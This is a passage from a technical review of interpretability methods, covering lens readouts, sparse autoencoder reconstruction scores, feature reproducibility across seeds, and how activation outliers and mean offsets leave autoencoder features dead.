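The lenses give different results when a model has to work out an unstated intermediate step. For a prompt that required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify a planet and then its color, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but produced meaningless fragments before about 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onward and largely missed the intermediate step. Across six kinds of prompt, the J-lens recovered the intermediate concepts best and the tuned lens worst, although the tuned lens was best at predicting the next token.

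Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix A was close to the identity, and that without the constant b its readouts were almost the same as the logit lens's. They interpret this to mean that the lens ignored the input and gained its advantage from b alone. This bears on claims that tuned lenses repair outliers, because if A had shrunk an outlier that was distorting the readouts, they should still have differed from the logit lens's after b was removed. In those layers, the tuned lens may match the model's output better only because b better reflects which tokens are common.

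The J-lens's formula suggests that it would not correct a mean offset. Suppose a coordinate is 2,000 at a middle layer and a later block adds −2,000 to cancel it. If that block adds the same amount regardless of small changes in h, the cancellation contributes nothing to the Jacobian, so Jh still contains the 2,000. Normalization makes this more likely. The derivative of RMSNorm is

(√d / ‖h‖)(I − uuᵀ), with u = h/‖h‖,

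where I is the identity matrix. When one coordinate makes up nearly all of h, u points almost exactly along that coordinate's axis. A small change in the outlier then barely alters what the next block receives, and passes through the residual stream nearly unchanged.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether outlier tokens affect the estimate of J. They tried excluding tokens with exceptionally long hidden states, leaving out the first few positions, and replacing averages with medians. The results changed little, so massive activations do not seem to distort the estimate much. These checks do not isolate single coordinates or show whether an offset distorts the readout after J has been estimated. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that the published code ignores the first 16 tokens of every prompt because attention sinks there make the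 statistics unrepresentative.

Petrowitsch and colleagues used the lenses to decode differences between the weights of an original model and a fine-tuned copy with a hidden behavior. Within single layers, the J-lens usually ranked words related to that behavior higher than the logit lens did. But it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, which often canceled the advantage when the researchers combined layers. This pattern resembles a constant bias toward those tokens. J itself could cause it by sending many directions toward a few large output coordinates. A mean offset in the hidden states cannot be the cause, because the method decodes weight differences. Repeating the analysis with those coordinates removed from J's output would test whether J is responsible.

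Another way to avoid the mismatch is to compare hidden states with other hidden states instead of with the output matrix. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) did this for image patches in 15 models that take both images and text, describing each patch by the words whose hidden states were most similar to the patch's own. An AI judge rated 68% of patches as interpretable with this method and 24% with the logit lens. This suggests that the logit lens can miss a lot of readable information, but LatentLens ranks neighbors by cosine similarity, which a few outlier dimensions can also control.

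## Reconstruction scores and feature rankings in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations and reconstructs each hidden state from a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, corresponds to something the model represents, such as a topic or a grammatical role. They usually judge an SAE by how much of the variance in the hidden states it reconstructs, and rank its features by how much the model's predictions worsen when each is removed. A dominant first principal component (PC1) distorts both measures.

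### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the TopK version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, they are

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), and x̂ = W_dec z + b,

where x is a hidden state with d coordinates and b is a learned constant. The encoder computes one number per feature, usually for many more than d features, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, with length 1. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore b plus at most k directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation in z. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

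Older SAEs use a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, instead of TopK. They limit the number of active features by adding an L1 penalty, λΣ|zⱼ|, to the loss. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty because TopK limits that number directly and the penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. Without this term, the loss does not penalize large activations.

The standard reconstruction score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average squared error divided by the total variance of the hidden states. An SAE with an FVU of 0.01 explains 99% of the variance.

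### What the variance score hides

Squared error splits exactly into a part along PC1 and a part outside it. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

FVU = w · FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) · FVU(content),

where content FVU is the same fraction computed outside PC1. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so error along it makes up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term gives

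FVU(content) ≈ FVU / (1 − w).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888, so content FVU is about 890 times the reported FVU. The table gives measured values for held-out text.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Content FVU | Content FVU ÷ FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 31 |
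| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Of the nine models measured, Qwen has the highest reported variance explained but the worst content score. Gemma-2-9B has the lowest reported variance explained, but four of the other models have worse content scores. Differences in variance explained across models therefore reflect the models' outliers more than their SAEs. Variance explained is also hard to use within one model. Copying PC1 alone would explain 99.89% of Qwen's variance, and reducing the SAE's content error by a third would raise variance explained only from 99.96% to 99.98%.

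The SAEs still learn a good deal outside PC1. Delisle and Tan compared them with a method that uses PC1 plus the 64 best other principal components for each token. That method left 36% of the content variance unexplained in GPT-2 and 47% in Qwen, while SAEs with 64 active features left 14% and 32% on the same data. Delisle and Tan also found a gap between total and content FVU in some published dictionaries. Its size depends on how the developers normalized or filtered the activations.

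An SAE can also score well overall but reconstruct some tokens badly. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained an SAE on Qwen3-8B that explained 77% of the variance overall. On the quarter of tokens with the longest hidden states, its reconstructions were 9.5 times too long and its score was −184, where predicting the mean would score 0. The two scores probably come from different sets of tokens, because errors of that size on a quarter of the tokens would also make the overall score strongly negative. The result agrees in direction with Delisle and Tan's, but its size is uncertain.

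### Important features that do not recur

SAE training starts from random weights, and different random seeds produce different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between their encoder directions and between their decoder directions. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

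Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found evidence that the features that matter most to the model still recur across runs. Deleting randomly chosen features that recurred in at least 95% of runs harmed reconstruction and prediction more than deleting four times as many features that recurred in at most 5%.

Delisle and Tan found the reverse at the very top of the importance ranking. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, usually with five seeds, 4d features and 64 active features per token. The text was Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. They measured a feature's importance by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set that feature to zero in the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with any direction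 in another seed's dictionary. They ignored features that almost never fire. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) connects that separate problem to outliers too.

On average, 47 of GPT-2's 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 27 of 50 random features. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, only 4 to 13% of the top 50 features were shared between runs, versus 47 to 63% of whole dictionaries. The gap was smaller in the two Llama models, where 38 to 40% of the top 50 were shared. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where PC1 is least dominant, the top 50 were more reproducible than the whole dictionary, with 87% and 92% shared.

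The same pattern appears within a single model. In Pythia-1.4B, the top-50 sharing rate was 14% at layer 3 and 8% at layer 12, but 96% at the last layer, where PC1 is no longer dominant.

These results are compatible with those of Gerasimov and colleagues. Across all features, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive rank correlation of 0.11 to 0.19 in every model that Delisle and Tan tested. The inversion affects only a small group of features at the top, which random sampling would rarely pick. In GPT-2, about 66% of the features ranked 51 to 150 were shared, well above the dictionary's average of 47%. PC1 was also probably much less dominant in Gerasimov and colleagues' data. Their GPT-2 SAEs explained 89% of the variance, less than PC1 alone would explain in Delisle and Tan's data.

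### Tiling one direction with many features

A TopK SAE can rebuild a single direction in more than one way. Suppose a hidden state is 100 along PC1 and zero elsewhere. One feature that points along PC1 can rebuild it with an activation of 100. Two features can also rebuild it if each lies 80 degrees from PC1 and they lean in opposite directions along some other axis u. Each then needs an activation of 288, which contributes 50 along PC1 and either 284 or −284 along u. The contributions along u cancel, so the reconstruction is again exact.

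The axis u can be any direction perpendicular to PC1, and the angle can vary too, so there are infinitely many exact solutions. TopK does not distinguish between them as long as the number of active features stays within k. If a second seed produces a pair tilted along a different perpendicular axis, the cosine between the two seeds' features is 0.03, far below the sharing threshold of 0.7. Delisle and Tan proved this for a hidden state that consists only of PC1. They call the partly aligned features "tiles" because together they cover PC1.

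Removing one tile exposes the part that the other had canceled:

| Features removed | Error along PC1 | Error along u | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of the two | 50 | 284 | 82,900 |
| Both | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |

Removing one tile causes about eight times the squared error of removing both. A feature can therefore rank as highly important because removing it adds a large false signal, even if it represents nothing the model uses.

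In the trained SAEs, whether a feature recurred across runs depended strongly on its alignment with PC1, measured as the squared cosine between the two directions. Features with an alignment below 0.01 recurred at the normal rate. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles with intermediate alignment, of which only 0 to 2.6% recurred. Five of the ten dictionaries contained one or two features with an alignment of at least 0.6, all of which recurred in every run. Tiles made up about 1% of the features but 2 to 66 times that share of the total importance.

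Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, had already found SAE features that reconstruct PC1 in Gemma-2-2B. Features that fire often tended to form pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE's activations cannot be negative, so such a pair is the simplest stable solution when PC1 can be positive or negative.

To test whether broken cancellation causes the damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 feature's contribution that lies outside PC1. In GPT-2 this reproduced 97.5% of the rise in loss, while removing only the part along PC1 reproduced about 1%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a tile with an alignment of 0.03 already has 97% of its squared length outside PC1. Removing the part outside PC1 also reproduced more than 100% of the rise in the Gemma models, where most of the top features are ordinary.

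A direct measure of cancellation is more convincing. For a group of PC1-aligned features, they divided the sum of the squared lengths of the separate contributions outside PC1 by the squared length of the combined contribution. This ratio is about 1 if the contributions are unrelated and larger if they partly cancel. It was 0.9 to 1.0 for random groups and ranged from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen for the PC1-aligned groups.

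Removing many tiles at once should instead harm the model mainly through the loss of PC1, as in the last row of the example. Qwen's results fit this prediction. When the top 50 features were removed one at a time, their parts along PC1 accounted for about 5% of the summed damage. When all 50 were removed together, removing only those parts caused 78% as much damage as removing the features' whole contributions.

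The proof does not fully carry over to real hidden states, which contain much more than PC1. Delisle and Tan retrained only the PC1-aligned features from 40 random starts and kept the rest of each dictionary fixed. None of the new sets came within 1% of the original set's reconstruction error. Different seeds also place these features in partly the same region of space, with an overlap of 0.36 in Qwen, compared with 0.04 expected by chance. The choice of features therefore varies between runs but is not completely arbitrary.

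The inversion also depends on how importance is measured. An alternative to setting a feature to zero is to replace its activation, wherever it fires, with another of its own nonzero values. This raised GPT-2's top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 83%, but Pythia-1.4B's only to 27.5%. Leaving the first position out of the loss also raised GPT-2's top-50 sharing, to 70%, so most of the distortion in GPT-2 comes from the massive activation on the first token.

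### Testing the cause with an L1 penalty

If the tiling varies because TopK ignores the size of activations, penalizing size should make it more consistent. In the example, the two tiles have a total activation of 576, while a single aligned feature needs only 100. Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty with weight β to the TopK loss on GPT-2, using five seeds for each value of β.

| β | Top 50 shared | Active features per token | Content FVU |
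|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.0 | 13.94% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 64.0 | 13.89% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.8 | 13.87% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.5 | 13.87% |

The penalty made the top features reproducible with almost no drawback, which is strong evidence that the objective causes the instability. However, aligned features did not replace the tiles, contrary to what the example suggests. The number of features with intermediate alignment rose from 65 to about 1,300 per seed. These features still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now recurred. The penalty is probably lowest for one particular way of rebuilding the whole hidden state, which different seeds can then find.

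The right strength for the sparsity penalty depends on the training setup. In another GPT-2 experiment, which also clipped large gradients, β = 0.3 switched off almost every feature. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) likewise adds sparsity penalties to TopK SAEs, to make features of vision models more interpretable.

Initializing one feature along PC1 was less successful. It reduced the typical number of tiles in GPT-2 from 65 to one and raised top-50 sharing to 68%, but content FVU worsened from 14.9% to 16.5%. Doubling the dictionary's width left the number of tiles almost unchanged, so a lack of features does not explain the tiling.

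A comparison of SAE types points to the same cause. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token. JumpReLU keeps any activation that exceeds its feature's threshold. A gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how strongly, and its sparsity penalty applies only to the first computation. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 features that the rankings share. These rankings covered only the 1,500 features with the largest activations, so some TopK figures differ from those given earlier.

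| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

Only the SAE type that penalizes the activations themselves had high sharing in every model. Results for gated SAEs vary widely and are sensitive to settings. In Pythia-6.9B, raising the gate penalty from 7 to 8 increased sharing from 15% to 77%. In GPT-2's gated SAEs, adding an L1 penalty with β = 0.1 only to the parameters that set activation size raised sharing from 11% to 89%, but adding it only to the shared encoder had no effect.

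Switching to ReLU with L1 makes reconstruction worse. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these SAEs explained 83% of the variance in GPT-2's activations with 62 active features, while TopK SAEs explained 89% with 64. Adding a small penalty to TopK seems to avoid most of that drop.

### Bypassing PC1 or excluding its features

Delisle and Tan propose two corrections that leave the objective unchanged. The first, PC1 bypass, removes PC1 before training and adds it back to the SAE's output. If μ is the mean hidden state and v is the unit vector along PC1, the bypassed part is p = (v · (x − μ))v. The SAE learns to rebuild x − μ − p, and the final reconstruction is its output plus μ + p. The language model still receives the PC1 signal it needs for its attention sinks.

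The second correction, post-hoc exclusion, requires no training. It drops every feature with a PC1 alignment of at least 0.01 from the importance ranking, which removes 0.7% to 3.9% of the features. The dictionary and its reconstructions stay the same.

| Model | All features shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50 after exclusion | Top 50 with bypass | Fall in content FVU with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
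| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 33.9% |
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 0.8% |

Bypass raised top-50 sharing to between 73 and 99.5% in every model with an inversion. Exclusion did about as well, so retraining is hardly necessary just to get a reliable ranking. The features that exclusion selects in GPT-2 have much smaller effects, with an average rise in loss of 0.013 instead of 0.097. The larger rise came mostly from the damage caused by removing tiles.

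Bypass improves reconstruction by a large amount only in Qwen, where content FVU fell by 33.9%, compared with 0.8 to 4.9% in the other eight models measured. It also reduced the harm to predictions from replacing hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions, by 44% in Qwen and by 0.6 to 11% in the other models. Part of the gain comes from storing an extra number per token, the PC1 value, in addition to 64 active features. With 63 features plus that value, bypass kept 99% of the gain in Qwen and 68 to 80% in three other models.

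Most of the remaining gain probably comes from freeing features to represent other information. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the standard SAE's 64 active features had an alignment of at least 0.01, which left almost none to represent anything else about those tokens.

Neither correction makes the full dictionary reproducible. With bypass, 44 to 68% of all features recurred across seeds, about the same as before except in Qwen, where the rate rose from 48% to 61%. Massive activations therefore explain why the top-ranked features differ between seeds, but not why so many other features do.

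Bypass also barely affects sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier can predict a label from a few SAE features. With 20 features, average accuracy over four text-classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Naihin and Stambler got larger gains with an encoder that selects features mainly by their cosine with the hidden state, so the hidden state's length has little influence on which features are active. Accuracy with the single best feature rose from 66.7% to 81.3% in Qwen3-8B, but by only 3.4 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B. Their study and the bypass study used different dictionary sizes and tasks.

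The effect on interpretability was mixed. One language model described each feature, and another used the description to predict where the feature would fire. Guessing would score 0.5. In Pythia-1.4B, bypass raised the average score for the top 100 features from 0.55 to 0.73. Scores also rose in GPT-2, two other Pythia models and Qwen, but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. Llama's tiles fire almost only on the start-of-text token, which makes them easy to describe, so its high score before bypass probably reflects trivial features. If so, features that do not recur can still get high interpretability scores.

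One test used the features to change whether a model prefers "is" or "are". Edits with five features from the original top 50 never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With features from the rankings corrected by post-hoc exclusion, edits succeeded in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. The corrected rankings contain more useful features, but these success rates were still well below the 65% that Gemma-2-2B reached with or without a correction.

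The sharing rates may overstate agreement, because features with similar directions do not necessarily fire on the same inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed matched features from two vision models and compared the effects on the output. The effects were nearly the same for only 12 to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. But many of these pairs had low cosines, and a rule requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71 predicted most outcomes correctly. A threshold of 0.7 on decoder directions alone is much looser. The "is" and "are" test is somewhat reassuring, because replacing the chosen features with their matches from another seed changed the edits' success rates by less than half a percentage point.

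### Vision transformers and crosscoders

Reconstruction scores are also distorted in DINOv2, a vision transformer in which PC1 holds 96.2% of the variance across image patches. Standard SAEs left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained but 34.3% of the content variance. Bypass reduced the unexplained content variance only to 33.3%. It also lowered the sharing rate for the whole dictionary from 28.8% to 16.6%, possibly because many of the standard SAE's features point partly along PC1 and therefore resemble each other. This experiment used only 512 training images, so its sharing rates are less certain than those for language models.

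Registers are extra tokens that take over the role of DINOv2's high-norm patches. In models with enough register capacity, PC1's share fell to about 4%, and total and content FVU nearly agreed. Content FVU in these models was 43 to 44%, so registers made total FVU a better measure of content reconstruction but did not make the activations easier to reconstruct. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) trains separate SAEs on registers, high-norm patches and ordinary patches to avoid mixing them.

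Delisle and Tan also tested crosscoders, which are SAEs that rebuild two sets of activations from one shared set of features. Researchers use them to compare layers or versions of a model. The four tests on Pythia-1.4B included pairing layers 12 and 16, and pairing an earlier training checkpoint with the final model. Only 3 to 4% of the top 50 features recurred across seeds, even though the ranking used reconstruction error instead of the model's loss. Bypassing PC1 in both inputs raised this to 83 to 93%, while bypassing a random direction did not. Bypassing PC1 also cut content FVU by 21 to 31%, compared with 1.6% for an ordinary SAE on the same model. A researcher using an uncorrected crosscoder could therefore mistake features that rebuild PC1 for important differences between two models.

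## Why large mean activations leave autoencoder features dead

A dead feature is one that never activates, so it takes up space in an SAE's dictionary without representing anything. In practice, Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it stays at zero for 10 million tokens, while Simon and colleagues check 100,000 held-out inputs, because they found that checking more hardly reduces the number of features counted as dead. When Gao and colleagues took no countermeasures, up to 90% of their features died.

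Dead features tend to stay dead because a feature at zero adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss gives no gradient for changing its weights. Most earlier work tried to revive them during training. Simon and colleagues instead asked why identical SAE settings left almost no features dead on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. They traced most of the difference to mean offsets.

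### Shift and signal

Before applying ReLU or TopK, an SAE's encoder computes one number per feature, called the pre-activation. At the start of training the biases are zero, and each feature's weight vector wᵢ is random with length 1. If μ is the mean activation, the pre-activation splits into two parts:

wᵢ · x = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ).

The first part, the shift, is the same for every input. The second, the signal, varies with the input.

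In Simon and colleagues' example, one coordinate is about 1,000 on every input, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The signal then also has a standard deviation of about 1, and its largest value over 100,000 inputs is typically a little above 4. Even a small weight on the constant coordinate can therefore outweigh the signal.

| Weight on the constant coordinate | Shift | Range of pre-activations | Result |
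|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −10 | −14 to −6 | Never fires |
| 0 | 0 | −4 to 4 | Depends on the input |
| +0.01 | +10 | 6 to 14 | Positive on every input |

Weights of this size are typical, since a random vector of length 1 with 4,096 coordinates has a weight of about 0.016 in each. About 39% of features would therefore never fire, another 39% would fire on every input, and only 22% would fire on some inputs but not others.

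Features can also die because of TopK, which Simon and colleagues' SAEs apply after ReLU. The features with the largest positive shifts are in the top k on almost every input, so a feature with a moderate positive shift may never be. Simon and colleagues call features that are always negative before ReLU "dead-by-ReLU" and positive ones that are never in the top k "dead-by-TopK".

### Predicting the death rate from gamma

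Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the offset with

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where σ is the vector of the coordinates' standard deviations. Only the two lengths matter. One coordinate with a mean of 1,000 has the same effect as ten with means of 316.

For random weights in d dimensions, the shifts of different features follow a normal distribution with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. The signal of a typical feature has standard deviation ‖σ‖/√d. Over N inputs, the signal is expected to exceed C of its standard deviations only once, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A feature whose shift is further below zero than that is dead by ReLU, so

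P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ).

With 100,000 inputs, C is 4.26. The number of dimensions cancels out, which makes γ comparable between models of different widths.

To survive TopK, a feature must also reach the level that only k of the n features exceed. When γ is large, the shifts set this level almost entirely, and

P(never in the top k) ≈ Φ(tₖ − C/γ), with tₖ = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n).

This second formula counts every feature that never fires, including those already dead under ReLU. The table assumes 100,000 inputs, 8,192 features and k = 64, which gives tₖ = 2.42.

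| γ | Average cosine | Dead by ReLU | Never in the top k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 8% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 34% | 98% |
| Very large | 1.00 | 50% | 99.2% |

The TopK formula is accurate only when γ is above about 3, because it ignores how much the signals of competing features raise the level. Including this effect changes the result at γ = 1 from 3% to about 20%.

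The second column follows from how Simon and colleagues measure γ. They scale each token's activation vector to the same length, because length does not affect which of the token's features rank highest. For vectors of equal length, the average cosine of random pairs is γ²/(1 + γ²), so γ measures anisotropy on a scale that grows without limit as the average cosine approaches 1.

### Tests on 454 layers

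Simon and colleagues used artificial activations with a single offset coordinate and found that the share of dead features rose steadily with γ, closely following the ReLU formula. Changing γ through the mean had the same effect as changing it through the standard deviations, which is good evidence that the ratio itself causes features to die.

Across untrained SAEs on 454 layers from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models, the rank correlation between γ and the death rate was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, with nothing fitted to the data. Neighboring layers of one model are similar, so this is weaker evidence than 454 independent cases would be. Token normalization also matters a great deal. In DINOv3-7B, a vision transformer whose tokens differ widely in length, γ correlated negatively with death (−0.61) when computed without normalization.

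The ReLU formula overestimates feature deaths when activations have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. These extremes can push a feature above zero despite a strongly negative shift. In layer 29 of ESM3, a protein language model, the largest signal over 100,000 inputs was typically 8.0 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution. Using C = 8 instead of 4.3 lowers the predicted death rate at γ = 10 from 34% to 21%. Researchers can check for heavy tails by measuring the kurtosis of each coordinate.

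### Two routes to recovery

An SAE has a bias that can learn the mean, so training should eventually remove the offset. Simon and colleagues tracked this process on artificial data for up to 2 million steps, or about 8 billion inputs.

At γ = 20, features that were dead because TopK never selected them recovered within about 200,000 steps. At first, a few features pointing along the mean fire on every input, and their large activations reconstruct the offset. Once they learn to do this, their activations shrink, and other features can enter the top k. Recovery was equally fast with the bias held fixed.

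Features that were dead by ReLU could recover only through the bias, so they stayed dead when the bias was held fixed. A learned bias moved about 99% of the way to the mean within 200,000 steps for γ up to 5, but only about 90% of the way after 2 million steps at γ = 20. At γ of 30 or more, it moved 50 to 70% of the way, and 75 to 90% of features were still dead.

The bias learns slowly for two reasons. First, changing a weight by 0.001 on a coordinate of 1,000 changes the pre-activation by 1, while changing the bias by 0.001 moves that coordinate by only 0.001, so features learn to rebuild the mean long before the bias does. Second, once they have, little error is left to move the bias toward the mean. In a run that trained only the bias, it reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, while in normal training it had reached only 87% after a million.

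Recovery time therefore depends on the absolute size of the mean, while γ alone determines how many features start dead. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and start with about 98% of features dead. After the same amount of training, 98% were still dead in AlphaFold3, where the mean has a length of about 80,000, and 83% in ESM3, where it is about 500. This difference is plausible because Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, so at a rate of 0.001, a bias coordinate can move only about 100 in 100,000 steps.

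### Why the auxiliary loss helps only at moderate gamma

The best-known method for reviving dead features is AuxK, introduced by Gao and colleagues. It adds a loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Together with initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, it kept dead features to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4.

AuxK applies ReLU before using the dead features, so those with negative pre-activations still get no gradient. Simon and colleagues found that it does not make the bias learn faster. It helps by preventing new deaths. When the activations of the features that rebuild the mean shrink, the pre-activations of some features that had been firing fall below zero, and those features become dead by ReLU. At γ = 20, these new deaths offset about half of the recovery from death by TopK. AuxK prevents almost all of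 these deaths by keeping the pre-activations of borderline features above zero.

At γ = 30, nearly as many features newly die as recover, even with AuxK. Most features that are dead by ReLU at this γ were also dead from the start, and AuxK cannot revive them. AuxK therefore helps most when γ is between about 10 and 20. On the real models with the most severe offsets, it left at least 75% of features dead.

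### Centering the inputs

If the bias starts at μ instead of zero, the shift disappears and every pre-activation varies around zero. This is equivalent to subtracting the mean from every input, but it adds no computation when the SAE runs. This initialization reduced dead features at the start of training from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3.

The features that survived were also more useful. Simon and colleagues tested how many of 187 annotated biological concepts the features at layer 24 of ESM3 captured. They counted a concept as captured if at least one feature predicted it with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.7.

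| Features in the SAE | Concepts without centering | Concepts with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centered SAE captured more concepts than an uncentered one four times its size. The test included only concepts that an earlier protein model's features captured at least moderately well, so the counts measure the SAEs' relative quality, not how much of biology they cover.

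Earlier studies had also used centering, but inconsistently and without explaining when it was necessary. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a related method from Anthropic. They start the reconstruction bias at zero but choose each feature's encoder bias so that the feature fires on a set share of a data sample. This cancels the shift that the mean causes in each feature, without computing the mean. They consider this method important for avoiding dead features, though they did not test each of their choices separately.

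The mean is not always the right center, because a massive activation on a few tokens can pull it far from where most tokens lie, as happened in the spike column of the six-token table. Simon and colleagues therefore use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations, which a few extreme tokens barely affect. Using the median instead of the mean made little difference for 15 of the 19 models. The table shows the share of features that were dead before training in one layer of each of the other four models. ModernBERT is a recent successor to BERT.

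| Model | No centering | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

The same problem may affect Qwen-2.5-7B, where Delisle and Tan subtracted the ordinary mean before training. Only 5,098 of 14,336 features fired on more than about 0.1% of tokens, and this rose to 7,638 when they also removed PC1. About 1.9% of tokens had very long hidden states. If these tokens account for all the variance along PC1, subtracting the mean shifts all the other tokens by about four times the size of their remaining variation (γ ≈ 4). The same calculation gives a γ of only about 0.7 for GPT-2, where 2,962 of 3,072 features passed the threshold. Neither study tested this explanation, but training the Qwen SAE with the geometric median instead of the mean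 would test it.

Centering also does not prevent features from dying during training. On centered activations from an image generator, a strong L1 penalty raised the share of dead features from zero to about 80%. Templeton, Batson and Henighan (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, had earlier blamed this penalty for a large group of features that almost never fired. They found that training had put nearly all of these features' encoder weight on inputs that were consistently nonzero, where it acted as an extra negative bias. A constant offset can therefore help switch features off during training as well as before it.

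### When a few directions hold the variance

Centering failed in one case, the middle layer of the genomic model Evo1. It reduced the share of features dead at the start of training from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. In Evo1, 4 of the 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the centered activations vary along only one direction. Each feature's pre-activation is then its weight along that direction times the input's position on it. The k features with the largest positive weights fire when the position is positive, and the k with the most negative weights fire when it is negative. At most 2k features can therefore ever fire, or 128 of 8,192 when k is 64, even though no feature has a shift.

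Whitening reduced initial death in Evo1 to zero. Standardizing each coordinate reduced it only to 49%, because the dominant directions do not lie along single coordinates. Whitening also changes what the SAE learns, since errors in directions that had little variance now count as much as errors in any other direction. This change is not necessarily harmful. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Saraswatula and Klindt, 2025) found that whitening improved sparse probing.

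After centering, 21 to 26% of features were also dead in the first layers of ESM3, two other protein models and DINOv3-7B. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank, an estimate of how many directions share the variance, is below about 2% of the number of coordinates. This threshold is only a rough guide. Three of the layers they list fall below it, but centering alone left at most 2.3% of those layers' features dead.

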